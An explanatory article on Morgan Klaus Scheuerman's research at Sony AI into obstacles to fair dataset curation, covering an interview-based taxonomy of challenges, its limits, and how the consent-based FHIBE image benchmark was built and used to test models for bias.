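# Morgan Klaus Scheuerman's work at Sony AI on fair and responsible dataset curation

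## The research and the evidence behind it

Morgan Klaus Scheuerman is a research scientist on the AI Ethics team at Sony AI, Sony Group's AI research arm. He studies how people make datasets about other people. In machine learning, a dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, sentences or medical records, used to train or test a model. Dataset curation is the work of planning that collection, gathering and labeling its contents, and checking, releasing and maintaining them. Much of Scheuerman's research at Sony AI concerns the obstacles curators face when they try to do this work fairly. He also co-authored the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which, according to AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), contains over 10,000 images of people, collected with consent, for testing computer-vision models for bias.

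Scheuerman came to the subject from human-computer interaction, the study of how people design and use computing systems. His Sony AI staff profile lists a doctorate and a postdoctoral post in information science at the University of Colorado Boulder, and a 2021 Microsoft fellowship for work on identity characteristics in AI. He has written most about race and gender. In a 2020 study of face-image databases, Scheuerman, Wade and two co-authors found that database makers presented both as "insignificant, indisputable, and apolitical". He had also found that facial analysis software frequently misidentifies people who are not white, male and cisgender (having a gender identity that matches their birth sex). As a graduate student he wanted to understand why, according to the profile *How computers see race and gender*. He told the university, "I want to know when and where decisions are made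 in the pipeline," and he brought that question to Sony AI.

Scheuerman had already studied dataset curation through documents. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) sampled 114 publications from a collection of nearly 500 datasets in computer vision, the branch of AI that analyses images and video, and read what the makers had written about their work. The makers valued efficiency, universality, impartiality and work on models. They gave little attention to care, context, work on data, or positionality, which is how a person's background and social position shape their judgements. Documents are limited as evidence, though, because a curator who wanted to ask every subject for permission but could not afford to will rarely say so in a paper.

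### Bias, consent and pay

Bias is the most familiar problem with human-centric datasets, which focus on people's faces, bodies or cultural concepts. A model tends to do worse on people who are scarce in its training data, and an earlier audit by Buolamwini and Gebru, which Scheuerman and colleagues cite, found darker-skinned women heavily underrepresented in widely used face datasets. If a test dataset has the same gap, a developer may never notice that the product fails them. Documentation often lacks the information needed to spot such gaps. In the 2021 sample, 41 of the 100 datasets that contained people came with information about the subjects' social and demographic diversity.

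Missing consent is harder to fix after a dataset has been built. Curators have built many of the most commonly used image datasets by scraping, or automatically copying material from websites, which requires no contact with the people in the pictures. In one case that Scheuerman and colleagues describe, researchers collected photographs of faces before and after plastic surgery from the web because privacy concerns made such pictures very hard to obtain otherwise. Only five of the 100 datasets containing people mentioned review by an ethics board. Scraping also makes bias harder to find, because curators who never speak to the people pictured can't ask for details such as their age or ancestry. Sony AI's ethics team observed in *Navigating Responsible Data Curation Takes the Spotlight at NeurIPS 2023* (2024) that images scraped without consent lack the accompanying information that a thorough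 fairness check needs.

Curators pay data workers to collect, label or check data, often through a company known as a data vendor. The makers of one image dataset reported a total cost of less than $250 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and presented this as a selling point. Human annotators worked on 63 of the datasets in the 2021 sample, and four of the papers reported whether the annotators were compensated. Dataset makers who didn't report compensation may still have paid well, so the count is better evidence of what authors thought worth mentioning than of what workers earned.

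Curators who care about fairness might have any of these problems in mind, or all of them. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, therefore asked curators for their own definitions and drew three dimensions of fairness from the answers:

- Composition concerns what a dataset contains, and in particular whether it represents a diversity of people and places. One participant found "lots and lots" of web images from India, Japan and the United States but had difficulty finding any from the Middle East and Africa.
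- Process concerns the treatment of the people involved: fair pay for data subjects and data workers, and recognition for curators. Another participant thought the workers' pay was fair across countries but could not get the exact figures, which were confidential.
- Release concerns how transparent and openly accessible the finished dataset is. A participant who had worked on a clinical dataset learned that French privacy law ruled out releasing it.

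The clinical case also shows that the dimensions can conflict, since the law that protected the patients kept other researchers from using or inspecting the data. Consent has no fixed place in the scheme. The paper defines process by pay and recognition. Sony AI's own summary, *Exploring the Challenges of Fair Dataset Curation* (2024), widens the term to cover respect for contributors' rights, where consent fits best. Other classifications give consent a definite place. *TEDI* (2025), a set of 143 indicators for comparing dataset documentation, lists it under autonomy, next to control. Scheuerman continued to use the three dimensions in a 2025 workshop he led, *Responsibly Training Foundation Models*, which applied them to the training data for foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks.

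### The interview study

Sony AI's researchers and many others had already published advice on responsible curation, but Zhao and colleagues thought that much less was known about what happens when curators try to act on it. Between November 2023 and March 2024, the team held 30 semi-structured interviews of 45 to 60 minutes each, working from prepared questions and following up on the answers. They asked participants how they or their organisation defined fairness, how they had gone about collecting a fair dataset and what had proved difficult. They also asked for an example of a trade-off, in which participants had given something up to make a dataset fairer or accepted less fairness to get something else.

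After two pilot interviews, the researchers contacted 204 people. They began with creators of public datasets, moved on to social media and mailing lists, and also took suggestions from participants. To qualify, a person had to have curated at least one fair dataset, and the researchers deliberately left "fair" undefined. Of the 204, 95 did not reply, 51 declined and 28 did not meet the criteria, which left 30. Each received a $75 gift card or the local equivalent. The researchers report reaching thematic saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes.

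Only the team members from Arizona State University (Pooja Chitre, Shawn Walker and Kathleen Pine) recruited and interviewed participants. Chitre transcribed the recordings and removed names, institutions and dataset titles. The rest of the team, including the three authors at Sony AI, saw only the redacted transcripts.

Zhao, Scheuerman, Jerone Andrews of Sony AI and Pine then coded the interviews by labelling passages so that similar remarks in different interviews could be found and compared. They took their first labels from the existing literature. All four coded the same interview separately, compared results and revised the labels, then repeated this with a second interview. Once they agreed on what each label meant, they divided the remaining interviews equally. Each member of the research team proposed themes with supporting quotations, and the team settled the final list over four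 meetings.

The research produced the taxonomy named in the paper's title, which has two parts. The first follows the dataset lifecycle through five phases (requirements, design, implementation, evaluation and maintenance), building on earlier work by Hutchinson and colleagues. The second covers the curator's environment at increasingly broad levels: the individual contributor, the academic discipline, the organisation, the law, and society and politics.

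According to the paper's statement of contributions, Scheuerman helped to develop the coding scheme, took part in the analysis and drafted the manuscript with Zhao, with whom he shares first authorship. Zhao and Andrews conceived the project, and Andrews and Alice Xiang, who leads Sony's work on AI ethics, obtained the funding from Sony Research. Scheuerman is not among the five people credited with the interview questions. This may be because he joined Sony AI in April 2024, according to his entry in The Org's staff directory, which was the month after the interviews ended.

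Sony's funding matters somewhat. Sony employees helped to frame the questions and made up half of the coding group, and a company that builds datasets has an interest in how people explain the difficulty of building them. The division of labour reduced the risk that participants would hold back for fear of a large company learning who they were. They seem to have spoken freely. One referred to big companies' "responsible AI shenanigans", and the paper has a heading on ethics washing, the superficial promotion of fairness for the sake of reputation. As with most interview research, readers still have to take the selection of quotations on trust.

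### What thirty interviews can establish

Interviews of this kind are good for learning that an obstacle exists and how it comes about. A participant can explain that a vendor withheld pay figures and what followed, details that no published paper would give. But the interviews cannot establish how common an obstacle is, because follow-up questions differed between conversations. A participant who never mentioned vendors may have had no trouble with them, may have used none, or may have talked about something else. Counts of mentions would therefore mean little, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the challenges may not be universal or entirely representative.

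The make-up of the sample sets further limits.

| Characteristic | Participants (30 in all) |
|---|---|
| Role | 13 graduate students, 6 postdoctoral researchers, 4 faculty, 3 industry researchers, 2 institute researchers, 2 other |
| Workplace | 23 universities, 4 industry, 2 academic research institutes, 1 think tank |
| Type of data (some worked with more than one) | 16 language, 9 vision, 5 multi-modal (vision and language together), 3 tabular |
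| Location | 19 Northern America, 8 Europe, 1 Latin America and the Caribbean, 1 Western Africa, 1 Southern Asia |

Of the 30 participants, 23 were at universities and 13 were still graduate students, so money and academic credit were, unsurprisingly, prominent concerns. A well-funded company team might rank its problems quite differently, but four industry participants are too few to tell. Geography also matters because fairness depends heavily on local categories. Two participants used South Asian conditions to make this point, but only one of the 30 worked in the region.

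The type of data participants worked with matters most when applying the findings to images of people. More participants worked on language than on images, and some of the problems they described, such as quality filters that remove dialect, are specific to text. Other problems, such as vendor secrecy, also apply to images. However, the study's evidence on the consent of people in photographs comes from only a few participants, and the study is not solely about human-centric image datasets.

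Participants had to have curated at least one dataset that counted as fair. An abandoned attempt to build one did not qualify, so the taxonomy probably underrepresents the obstacles that stop projects altogether.

### Comparison with Orr and Crawford

A second interview study, Orr and Crawford's *The social construction of datasets* (2024), provides a partial check on the first. They interviewed 18 dataset creators for about an hour each between July and September 2022. They started from the most cited contemporary datasets, including LAION-5B and Common Crawl, two huge collections of web data, and found more participants through personal contacts and referrals. Two-thirds of the interviews were with people in the United States, and most participants worked at universities and non-profit organisations. Private-sector employees were generally reluctant to talk, and Orr and Crawford call their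 sample "by no means representative". In a companion paper, *Building Better Datasets* (2024), they drew seven recommendations from the interviews. Both samples lean towards North America and away from companies, so agreement between them is weak evidence about industry or the rest of the world.

The studies by Orr and Crawford and by Zhao's team agree on several points. Both report that a lack of money and time changes what goes into a dataset. One creator of a dataset showing people assembling IKEA furniture told Orr and Crawford that the team had wanted a balance of men and women but, under budget pressure, kept all its footage, in which men were overrepresented. Participants in both studies described filters meant to clean up text that also removed the language of minority groups. Creators in both had little idea who used their datasets after release, or for what. Both studies also found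 that data work has low status in the field. Their agreement about status is weaker evidence than it looks, because both teams cite the same earlier study on the subject, by Sambasivan and colleagues, and Zhao's team took its first coding labels from the literature.

The studies differ on who curators held responsible. Many of the creators in Orr and Crawford's study assigned responsibility to their legal departments or to the users of the data. One, who had worked on a large text dataset called C4, recalled that none of the nine people on the team was "the dataset person". Zhao and colleagues heard more from curators who felt the burden fell on them personally because their coworkers did not take fairness seriously. The findings probably differ because Orr and Crawford looked for influential datasets, while Zhao and colleagues looked for people who had tried to make fair ones. Since both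 studies still found problems with money, filtering and lost oversight, curators seem to run into these problems whether or not fairness is their aim.

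## Building a fair dataset, step by step

Zhao and colleagues sort the problems that arise during the dataset lifecycle into 16 challenges, and in an appendix they suggest remedies for 12 of them. They offer none for the other four: deciding how large a dataset should be, designing labels around missing data, finding a comparable benchmark, and removing misleading correlations. Most of the remedies are proposals, though other projects had already used a few. Interviews with curators cannot show whether a remedy works, but other researchers' experiments provide evidence about some of them.

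### Requirements

In the requirements phase, the curator decides what the dataset is for, what would make it fair, and how large it should be. Developers want large datasets for training, and one industry participant doubted that people would train on a fair dataset unless it was very large. But nobody can inspect billions of images or ask permission from everyone in them. Another participant noted that with a billion face images, nobody could identify and contact each person. A small dataset built for one application is easier to oversee and may also serve its users better, though developers may ignore it.

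Two participants responded by focusing on evaluation datasets, which developers use to test models. These can be much smaller than training sets, as FHIBE is, but they can only reveal bias. A developer who learns that a model fails on some group still needs other data to fix the model.

The curator must also choose a definition of fairness. One participant counted more than two dozen in the literature, and each leaves something out. If a curator spread a thousand photographs evenly over six regions, six skin tones and four times of day, each combination would have about seven, and adding age groups would leave even fewer. The right definition also depends on the country. A participant pointed out that race does not work in a South Asian country as it does in the United States, so a dataset balanced by American categories could miss the divisions that matter there.

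Zhao and colleagues recommend asking affected communities to help set and evaluate the criteria. They propose adapting for datasets the approach of a project in which community members deliberated about the design of AI systems. The curator would still have to decide which communities to ask and what to do when they disagree.

### Design

The next step is to choose the label scheme, the attributes and categories that describe the data. Fine categories preserve differences between people, but coarse ones are easier to fill and leave more examples in each. For example, two participants said that the usual binary coding of gender in medical data erases many gender identities. One of them had no better information because the healthcare system did not record any. Participants sometimes used schemes they thought inadequate because they lacked the time or data for anything better.

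Researchers who later use a dataset may also drop its fine-grained categories. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, cites a finding that 42% of experiments excluded minorities during preprocessing by dropping categories with few people in them.

Zhao and colleagues advise curators to weigh the trade-off openly and to report both the data collection they would ideally have done and what they actually did. They also recommend category schemes that can accommodate new categories later. For example, researchers added demographic labels to Open Images, a large image dataset, after its release. Annotators could add those labels by looking at the pictures. Gender identity is harder to add because neither a photograph nor a hospital record with binary categories contains it, so someone would have to ask the patients. Publishing the ideal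 scheme would at least help the next curator know what to ask.

Sometimes curators lack the data for a better scheme. One participant wanted to cover more languages but had training data only for Spanish and Arabic. Another spent two years downloading material by hand because the source did not permit scraping. Curators can make such gaps visible by reporting the ideal scheme, but they will still lack the data.

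### Implementation: collecting the data

The web is a convenient source of pictures, but people upload them for their own reasons. A participant noticed that the stoves in ImageNet, a widely used image dataset, look clean and new because many of the pictures came from shops selling them. A model trained on those pictures may do worse in a kitchen with an old stove. Hospitals and private companies hold data that could fill some gaps, but outsiders often cannot get it. Zhao and colleagues suggest using community platforms and public repositories alongside the web. They also propose that organisations invest in public data trusts or consortia for large-scale data.

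Participants were sceptical that synthetic data, which a computer generates, could remove the need to find people missing from a dataset. One argued that it might fill in missing points but would still come from "the same underlying data distribution". A generator trained on few people from a region has little information to draw on when producing more of them. Munir and colleagues add that synthetic data can hide the exclusion of real people or be used to get around data protection law. It is also difficult to check, because people can only spot-check a synthetic dataset with millions of examples.

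The alternative is to pay people in underrepresented regions to collect new data. A participant who had tried this found that costs rose as the regions got smaller, and that collectors might need smartphones before they could start. Munir and colleagues report that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies are restricted to smartphones, which most annotation tasks do not support. Designing the tasks for phones would presumably let more people contribute.

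Zhao and colleagues recommend partnerships with universities, non-profit organisations and community groups that already work in the region. Dollar Street's makers took this approach, collecting geographically diverse images with the Gapminder foundation and individual photographers. Their work shows that such partnerships are feasible, but not that they cost less than hiring a vendor or produce better data.

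### Implementation: labelling the data

Annotators who know the subject can give better labels. One participant said that a local expert in architecture can identify building styles more reliably than a stranger. But such experts are hard to hire, and another participant struggled to find medical experts to label radiology data even at $75 to $100 an hour. A curator who wants annotators from varied backgrounds may also face a legal obstacle, because in some countries it can be illegal to ask workers about parts of their personal lives.

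Zhao and colleagues advise curators to learn which attributes the law protects and to judge annotators' suitability without asking about sensitive ones, since disclosing their sexuality, for example, can put workers in danger. They also recommend training annotators in the cultural significance of the material. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) criticises people who commission data work for making naive assumptions about workers' identities and for improvising qualification tasks that fail to respect workers' expertise. A curator who replaces personal questions with a hasty test could easily make the same mistake.

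Even well-qualified annotators differ in how they see the material. Scheuerman, Allison Woodruff and Jed Brubaker examined this in computer vision in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (2025), interviewing and observing data workers who were freelancers or employees of outsourcing firms. Woodruff and Brubaker are not part of the Sony team, and the study is separate from the interviews with curators. Clients often expect data workers to apply identity concepts, from demographic categories to items of clothing, quickly and objectively.

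The researchers found that workers' positionality influenced their decisions during both collection and labelling. The resulting biases involved more than right and wrong answers. In a hypothetical example, workers in two countries who are told to label "formal" clothing might mark different garments, each correctly by local custom. When clients' instructions did not address positionality, social biases could enter the data unintentionally. Scheuerman and colleagues therefore do not attribute the problem to workers alone. Clients and others also bring their own perspectives, and there are wide gaps between what clients expect and how workers see the task. The researchers propose an approach called "positional (il)legibility", which accepts positionality as part of classification instead of trying to remove it as bias.

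Interviews and observation do not measure how much the labels would change with different workers or instructions. Two later studies tested ways of bringing annotators' backgrounds into the task, though both used text.

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of short texts. The workers indicated which parts of their identity or background felt relevant, highlighted the words that influenced them and explained their reasoning. They deliberated more slowly, considered other people's viewpoints and recognised the limits of their own knowledge. Some of the reflection was emotionally demanding. Workers took 32 minutes on average for a task with two rounds of labelling, which at £9 an hour comes to £4.80 per person. Doing this for every label in a large dataset would be hard to afford, so a curator would probably have to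 reserve it for contested ones.

*Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared groups of 60 and 44 participants. Prompting annotators to draw on lived experience increased the variety of their labels and made them more sensitive to harm. Annotators whom the researchers had not screened for the relevant experience gained the most in how strongly they identified with the material, which is encouraging for curators who cannot ask about personal background. But the participants were English speakers in North America, and the 30 test items were artificial and chosen to be difficult. The researchers regard the measured effects as an upper bound.

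A vendor can supply many workers quickly, but it may conceal who they are and what they earn, so the curator can't check for bias or fair pay. One participant found that a platform's design also prevented workers from giving direct feedback. Zhao and colleagues recommend contract clauses on workers' identities and pay, followed by regular audits. They also want the field to evaluate vendors on transparency and ethical practice, perhaps by adapting vendor scorecards from management studies. They report no trial of these measures with data vendors. A graduate student with a small order probably has little power to insist on such clauses, so a shared evaluation may matter more. Disclosure also has limits, because workers have their own reasons for keeping personal details private.

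A poor translation can change the meaning of a label. The problem is more serious when it leads data subjects to consent to something other than what the curator intended. One team relied on its translators to make decisions about the Spanish because some of its members did not know the language well. The proposed remedy is to have someone on the team who understands both the project and the language, or to seek help from local organisations and language schools.

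Seven participants worried about fair treatment of data workers. Zhao and colleagues call for clear rules on hiring, training and evaluation, transparent pay, and chances for workers to advance. In the main text, they set the local minimum wage as the floor for pay. The argument for fair treatment is practical as well as moral. Munir and colleagues describe workers who fear losing their pay and so guess what the client wants instead of giving their honest judgement. *Better pay clearer guidance*, an Oxford commentary, argues that developers have an economic reason to raise pay and improve instructions, because better annotation can lead to better AI systems. The commentary draws on evidence that the way clients write instructions affects both the accuracy and the difficulty of the work, so this part of the advice is better supported than most.

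### Evaluation

After collecting the labels, curators check them. A common method is to have several people label each item, keep the majority's answer, and report in the accompanying paper how often the annotators agreed. This suits questions with a right answer, such as whether a picture contains a dog, but it can mislead when the question is subjective.

Suppose five annotators judge whether a post is offensive, and three say yes and two say no. A majority vote labels the post offensive and discards the other two judgements. Of the ten possible pairs of annotators, only four agree: three pairs who said yes and one pair who said no. Five people tossing coins would agree in five pairs on average. A reviewer may take the lower figure as a sign of careless work, even if all five annotators read the post closely and really do disagree.

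Zhao and colleagues suggest keeping the individual judgements and asking annotators to explain them. The explanations are important because two people clicking at random could also produce a 3–2 split. A developer who uses the data to build a content filter must still decide whether to remove the post, but can see that the annotators disagreed about it.

One such method, jury learning, lets a developer choose the make-up of a simulated panel of annotators and see how that panel would judge an item. Munir and colleagues report that changing the panel altered 14% of decisions about whether content was toxic. This is good evidence that the choice of annotators matters, but it doesn't show which panel a developer should choose. Other projects replace voting with discussion. In WikiBench, Wikipedia community members work together to select, label and discuss examples for an evaluation dataset,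 but few datasets have an established community to draw on.

Keeping every judgement does not help with items that a filter has already removed. Some text filters discard dialect, and image filters can also exclude particular groups. Munir and colleagues cite research in which filters based on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, excluded LGBTQ+ people and older women at higher rates than they appeared in the raw data. A curator could check for this by comparing the dataset before and after filtering.

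Curators also have to show that the finished dataset is useful, usually by comparing it with an established one, but a new kind of fair dataset may have nothing comparable. One participant, who had built a geographically diverse dataset, said that measuring its fairness required another fair dataset, which did not exist, so "you are arguing in circles". Reviewers may recognise only an older benchmark, even if it is unsuitable or has fairness problems of its own. This is one of the challenges for which Zhao and colleagues give no remedy.

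Some participants doubted that fairness can be measured at all. Others used indicators such as demographic diversity, which are easy to report but cover only part of what people mean by fairness. Zhao and colleagues recommend adding interviews with data workers, which may uncover biases or ethical problems that these indicators don't capture. They also want journals and conferences to require more critical reflection on a dataset's limitations. They do not report testing either recommendation.

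Spurious correlations are patterns in a dataset that are irrelevant to the task but that a model can exploit. Munir and colleagues describe medical images in which hospital logos served as clues to the diagnosis. A model could score well on these images by recognising the hospital, then fail on patients elsewhere. Curators can remove a logo once they notice it, but Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research that found correlations with demographic attributes throughout visual datasets. They conclude that finding and removing every one is virtually impossible and propose no remedy, though curators can still look for the most damaging ones and document them.

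### Maintenance

A dataset can become less fair after release without anyone changing it. Some curators distribute links to images instead of copies, partly to reduce copyright risk, and links break. If a dataset begins with 1,000 pictures from each of two regions and 300 links from one region fail, it is no longer balanced. One participant's team wrote scripts that periodically checked whether the items were still available.

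Finding replacements is harder, especially for people and places that were difficult to photograph. Zhao and colleagues advise curators to plan for this in the design phase by identifying similar sources or holding back some of the collected data as a reserve. But a reserve leaves fewer pictures in the released dataset, including pictures from rare regions, where curators have the fewest to spare.

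Citations don't reliably show who uses a dataset after release, because a paper may cite it for its ideas without using the data. One participant discovered a misuse only when a researcher wrote to ask about confusing results. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring users to register, as ImageNet does, or giving the dataset a permanent digital identifier. Curators can also use a central repository. With registration, the curator knows who downloaded the data, but not what they did with it or whether they passed it on, and the dataset becomes slightly less open. An identifier keeps access open but doesn't record users' names.

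None of these measures lets the people in the pictures track their own images. In *From Human to Data to Dataset*, Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2023) examined datasets built from public websites, public places and public records, and concluded that current practices make it extremely difficult for data subjects to trace their images through collection, distribution and, in some cases, retraction. They identify two linked barriers: people do not know they are in a dataset, and they lack control over what happens to their images. A register of users could help a curator pass on a deletion request, but people can make one only if they know their picture is in the dataset.

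## FHIBE as a test of the advice

The people in FHIBE's photographs should know that they are in the dataset, because they submitted the pictures themselves or signed a form agreeing to appear. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (*Nature*, 2025), Xiang, Andrews and colleagues describe how they made the dataset and what they found when they tested existing models on it.

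Scheuerman is the 20th of the paper's 25 authors. Xiang started and led the project. The team began collecting data after 23 April 2023, about a year before Scheuerman joined Sony AI, and the latest photograph dates from January 2024. He therefore probably had little to do with the original design or data collection. In Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025), he comments on the work as a specialist in how datasets represent identity. He thought that letting participants label themselves "really showed respect for autonomy". The paper also cites two of his earlier studies of automatic gender recognition when it discusses the harm of guessing people's gender from pictures.

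Collection for FHIBE began before the first of the 30 interviews, so the dataset did not grow out of the taxonomy either. Its forerunner is a set of recommendations that Andrews, Zhao and colleagues published in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023), a paper Scheuerman did not co-write. They argued that curators should settle ethical questions before collecting data, because a curator who documents a dataset afterwards can fit the account to whatever data came in. They recommended that curators first write a purpose statement covering the motive, the intended composition and the permitted uses. They also recommended that everyone identifiable in a picture give consent and be able to withdraw it easily, that data subjects supply the labels about themselves, and that contributors earn more than the local minimum wage. The FHIBE team adopted most of this advice but simplified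 some of the harder parts.

### Consent and withdrawal

Data vendors recruited the participants. Everyone pictured had to sign a consent form, including people who appeared beside the participant who submitted the photograph, and the copyright holder had to sign a separate agreement. Andrews and colleagues point out that a Creative Commons licence releases the copyright in a photograph but does not give permission to process the face in it. Curators sometimes assume that the licence covers both.

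Sony designed the consent forms to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Participants learned that their pictures would be public and that strangers might misuse them, for example to make deepfakes. To reduce pressure to join, the team told vendors not to reward people for recruiting others. It also told them to offer only ordinary technical support during sign-up, in case participants felt rushed through the consent form.

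All the materials were in English, and applicants had to answer two out of three multiple-choice language questions correctly. The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), which describes how the team made the dataset, reports that applicants had two attempts. Using only English avoided the translation problems that curators described to Zhao and colleagues, but it excluded people who could not read the language. The team also excluded residents of mainland China, of countries under US sanctions, and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Andrews and colleagues had specifically advised caution over biometric identifiers in those four states.

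Children could not take part either. Andrews and colleagues had proposed including them with a guardian's consent and the child's own agreement. Xiang told AIhub that children would have made the dataset more useful and diverse, but that their privacy and rights raised complicated questions. The participants are 18 to 75 years old, so developers cannot use FHIBE to test whether a model works on children.

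A participant can withdraw some or all of their data at any time and keep the payment. Sony verifies the person's identity, removes the data and releases a new version of the dataset, aiming to handle the request within 30 days. It then emails registered users to instruct them to delete the old version. Where possible, the team replaces a withdrawn image with one that matches it closely in pronouns, age group and ancestry.

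This goes well beyond what most datasets offer, but Sony does not track what registered users do with the data, so it has little way to confirm that they delete anything. Withdrawal also can't undo published results or software that someone has developed with the data. Some combinations of age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone have only one image, so a close replacement may not exist. Andrews and colleagues had suggested more active arrangements, such as letting participants approve each use or giving a board of participants a say in how others use the data, but FHIBE's procedure is closer to the minimum they recommended.

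### Labels and bystanders

Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, along with details such as their hairstyle and what they were doing. Annotators added labels that depend only on the picture, such as the outline of an arm or the position of a knee. Self-reporting avoids much of the guesswork by annotators. Andrews and colleagues note that annotators for one set of labels on Open Images could not assign an age group to 40.2% of the people.

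The team collected pronouns because people often share them publicly, whereas gender identity and sex can be more sensitive. It chose ancestry over race because racial categories differ between countries, while regions of ancestry mean roughly the same thing everywhere. In the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, the team acknowledges that some people do not know where their ancestors came from, and that neither pronouns nor ancestry necessarily matches a person's appearance.

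Skin tone was hard to label consistently. When the team compared vendors' labels with those of its own reviewers, agreement on apparent skin tone was 0.53 for one vendor and 0.48 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement on the outlines of bodies and clothes was at least 0.91. Many of the skin tone disagreements may be small, because there are six shades to choose from and the measure counts a neighbouring shade as a full disagreement. Even so, findings about skin tone need more caution than findings about age.

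Some photographs also showed passers-by, number plates or bank cards. Annotators marked these areas, and an image-generating model replaced them with invented background. The team preferred this to blurring faces because a tattoo or birthmark can identify someone whose face is hidden. Reviewers then checked every image by hand, partly because automated methods can be biased. About 10% of the images needed repainting. To check whether this had made them less useful for testing, the team ran models for four tasks on the images before and after repainting, and found no significant difference in performance.

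The team withheld other details that might expose participants. It publishes height, weight, pregnancy and disability only in aggregate, and gives just the month and approximate time of each photograph.

### Pay, vendors and fraud

Sony considered ten vendors, gave six a small trial and selected four. Three of those four supplied the images. Sony asked the vendors to report their minimum rate for each task in each region, then compared the rates with minimum-wage figures from the International Labour Organization. For countries without a usable figure, the team used the minimum wage of a country with similar GDP per person. The median payment to image subjects was 12 times the applicable minimum wage.

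That figure does not cover annotators, and it depends on estimates of how long the tasks took. Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?* states that all image subjects, annotators and reviewers received at least the local minimum wage. The paper says only that the team asked vendors to pay at least that much and checked the rates they reported. This improves on the secrecy that Zhao and colleagues' participants encountered, but it still relies largely on the vendors' honesty.

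Vendors also needed close supervision on diversity. Julienne LaChance, a researcher on the team, recalled that vendors met targets for each category separately but not in combination. For example, the pictures showed a range of skin tones, but the only people swimming or doing yoga were white. Someone testing a model on such pictures might mistake errors caused by swimming for errors caused by skin tone.

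The team collected 28,703 images. It rejected 6,868 for poor quality or failure to meet the specifications, and 5,855, about a fifth of the total, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms, which vendors were responsible for collecting. It removed another 3,848 because it suspected that the sender was not the person pictured.

Xiang and colleagues think their own ethical choices may have encouraged this fraud. Vendors offered more money for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit pictures of them. A minimum wage that varied by country gave people a reason to claim they lived somewhere richer. Participants could send old photographs, which made the pictures more natural but harder to verify. The team also did not ask for documents such as driving licences, to protect participants' privacy.

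After these removals, reviewers took a random sample of 400 of the 2,017 remaining people and searched for their pictures online. They found matches for 14 people, or 3.5%, and removed them. If the other 1,617 were similar, about 57 of them would also have pictures online. Many people post photographs of themselves, so a match does not prove fraud. But if a stranger submitted someone's picture, that person would probably not know to withdraw it.

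### What the dataset contains

The released dataset has 10,318 images of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries or areas. Xiang and colleagues compared it with 27 other human-centric datasets that researchers had used to evaluate fairness. Most of these were scraped, and their makers had withdrawn seven of them. Only four included any mention of consent from the data subjects. One of the four, Dollar Street, was collected without AI development as a stated purpose.

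Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing* pointed out that Meta had released an earlier fairness benchmark for computer vision, FACET, in 2023. FACET has about three times as many images as FHIBE, but it lacks the subjects' consent and their own descriptions of themselves.

Africa accounts for 44.7% of FHIBE's images, compared with 3% or less in FACET and two other widely used older datasets. Europe accounts for only 4.4%. A benchmark does not need to match the world's population, and FHIBE is very useful to developers who could not previously test their models on African faces. But only 0.3% of the images, or about 31, come from low-income countries, so almost all the African images come from better-off countries. Older people and people with lighter skin are also underrepresented, and removing suspicious images disproportionately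 affected both groups.

Asking for consent seems to have made FHIBE's pictures less varied. On a measure of visual diversity, FHIBE scored 69.6, above two other consent-based datasets (28.7 and 41.9) but below three collected without consent (86.2 to 151.2). People in FHIBE tend to stand near the centre of the frame and close to the camera. Many models scored higher on it than on scraped datasets, so a good result on FHIBE may not carry over to more cluttered pictures.

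### What it found in existing models

The team tested publicly available models on eight specialised tasks and also examined CLIP and BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures. Some of the results were:

| Task and model | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Face verification, FaceNet | she/her and he/him | accepted 60% and 82% of matching pairs |
| Face verification, CurricularFace | she/her and he/him | accepted 97% and 99% of matching pairs |
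| Labelling parts of the face, DML CSR | ages 18–29 and 60+ | accuracy score of 0.83 and 0.79 |
| Face detection, RetinaFace | she/her and he/him | detection score of 0.81 and 0.79 |
| Describing a person, CLIP | she/her and he/him | chose a description without gender for 38% and 69% |

In face verification, a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. The team set each model to wrongly accept only one in 1,000 pairs of different people, then counted how many genuine matches it recognised. FaceNet did much worse for people who use she/her pronouns. The team traced the gap to hairstyles, which varied more in this group. This suggests that a developer could reduce the gap by making the model less sensitive to hair, without collecting more pictures of women. The gap was much smaller for CurricularFace, which also suggests that the problem is not inherent in the task.

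The detailed labels also helped explain a contradiction between datasets. Person detection models did slightly better on people with darker skin in FHIBE, but slightly better on people with lighter skin in FACET. For one model, the team found that detection depended on how much of the body was visible, and that the difference by skin tone was no longer statistically significant among images showing most of the body. Someone using either dataset without such labels could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

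These explanations still rest on correlations. For instance, models generally did better on pictures from Angola than from Morocco, but the Angolan pictures showed people closer up and with more of their bodies visible. The team concluded that such rankings may reflect the photographs more than any bias in the models.

The evidence on BLIP-2 is less precise. The team asked it what the person in each picture had been convicted of, which no photograph can show. It gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use he/him pronouns. But the team chose this question because it drew more answers than an alternative (36% against 19%), and it counted an answer as toxic if it contained any word from a list that included "child" and "victim". The differences between groups are worrying, but the overall rate of toxic answers would probably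 change with another question or list. CLIP and BLIP-2 also date from 2021 and 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

### How finely it can test

Combining age group, pronouns, ancestry subregion and skin tone gives 1,234 groups in FHIBE. The largest has 1,129 images and the smallest has one. The median is nine, which is too few for a reliable test.

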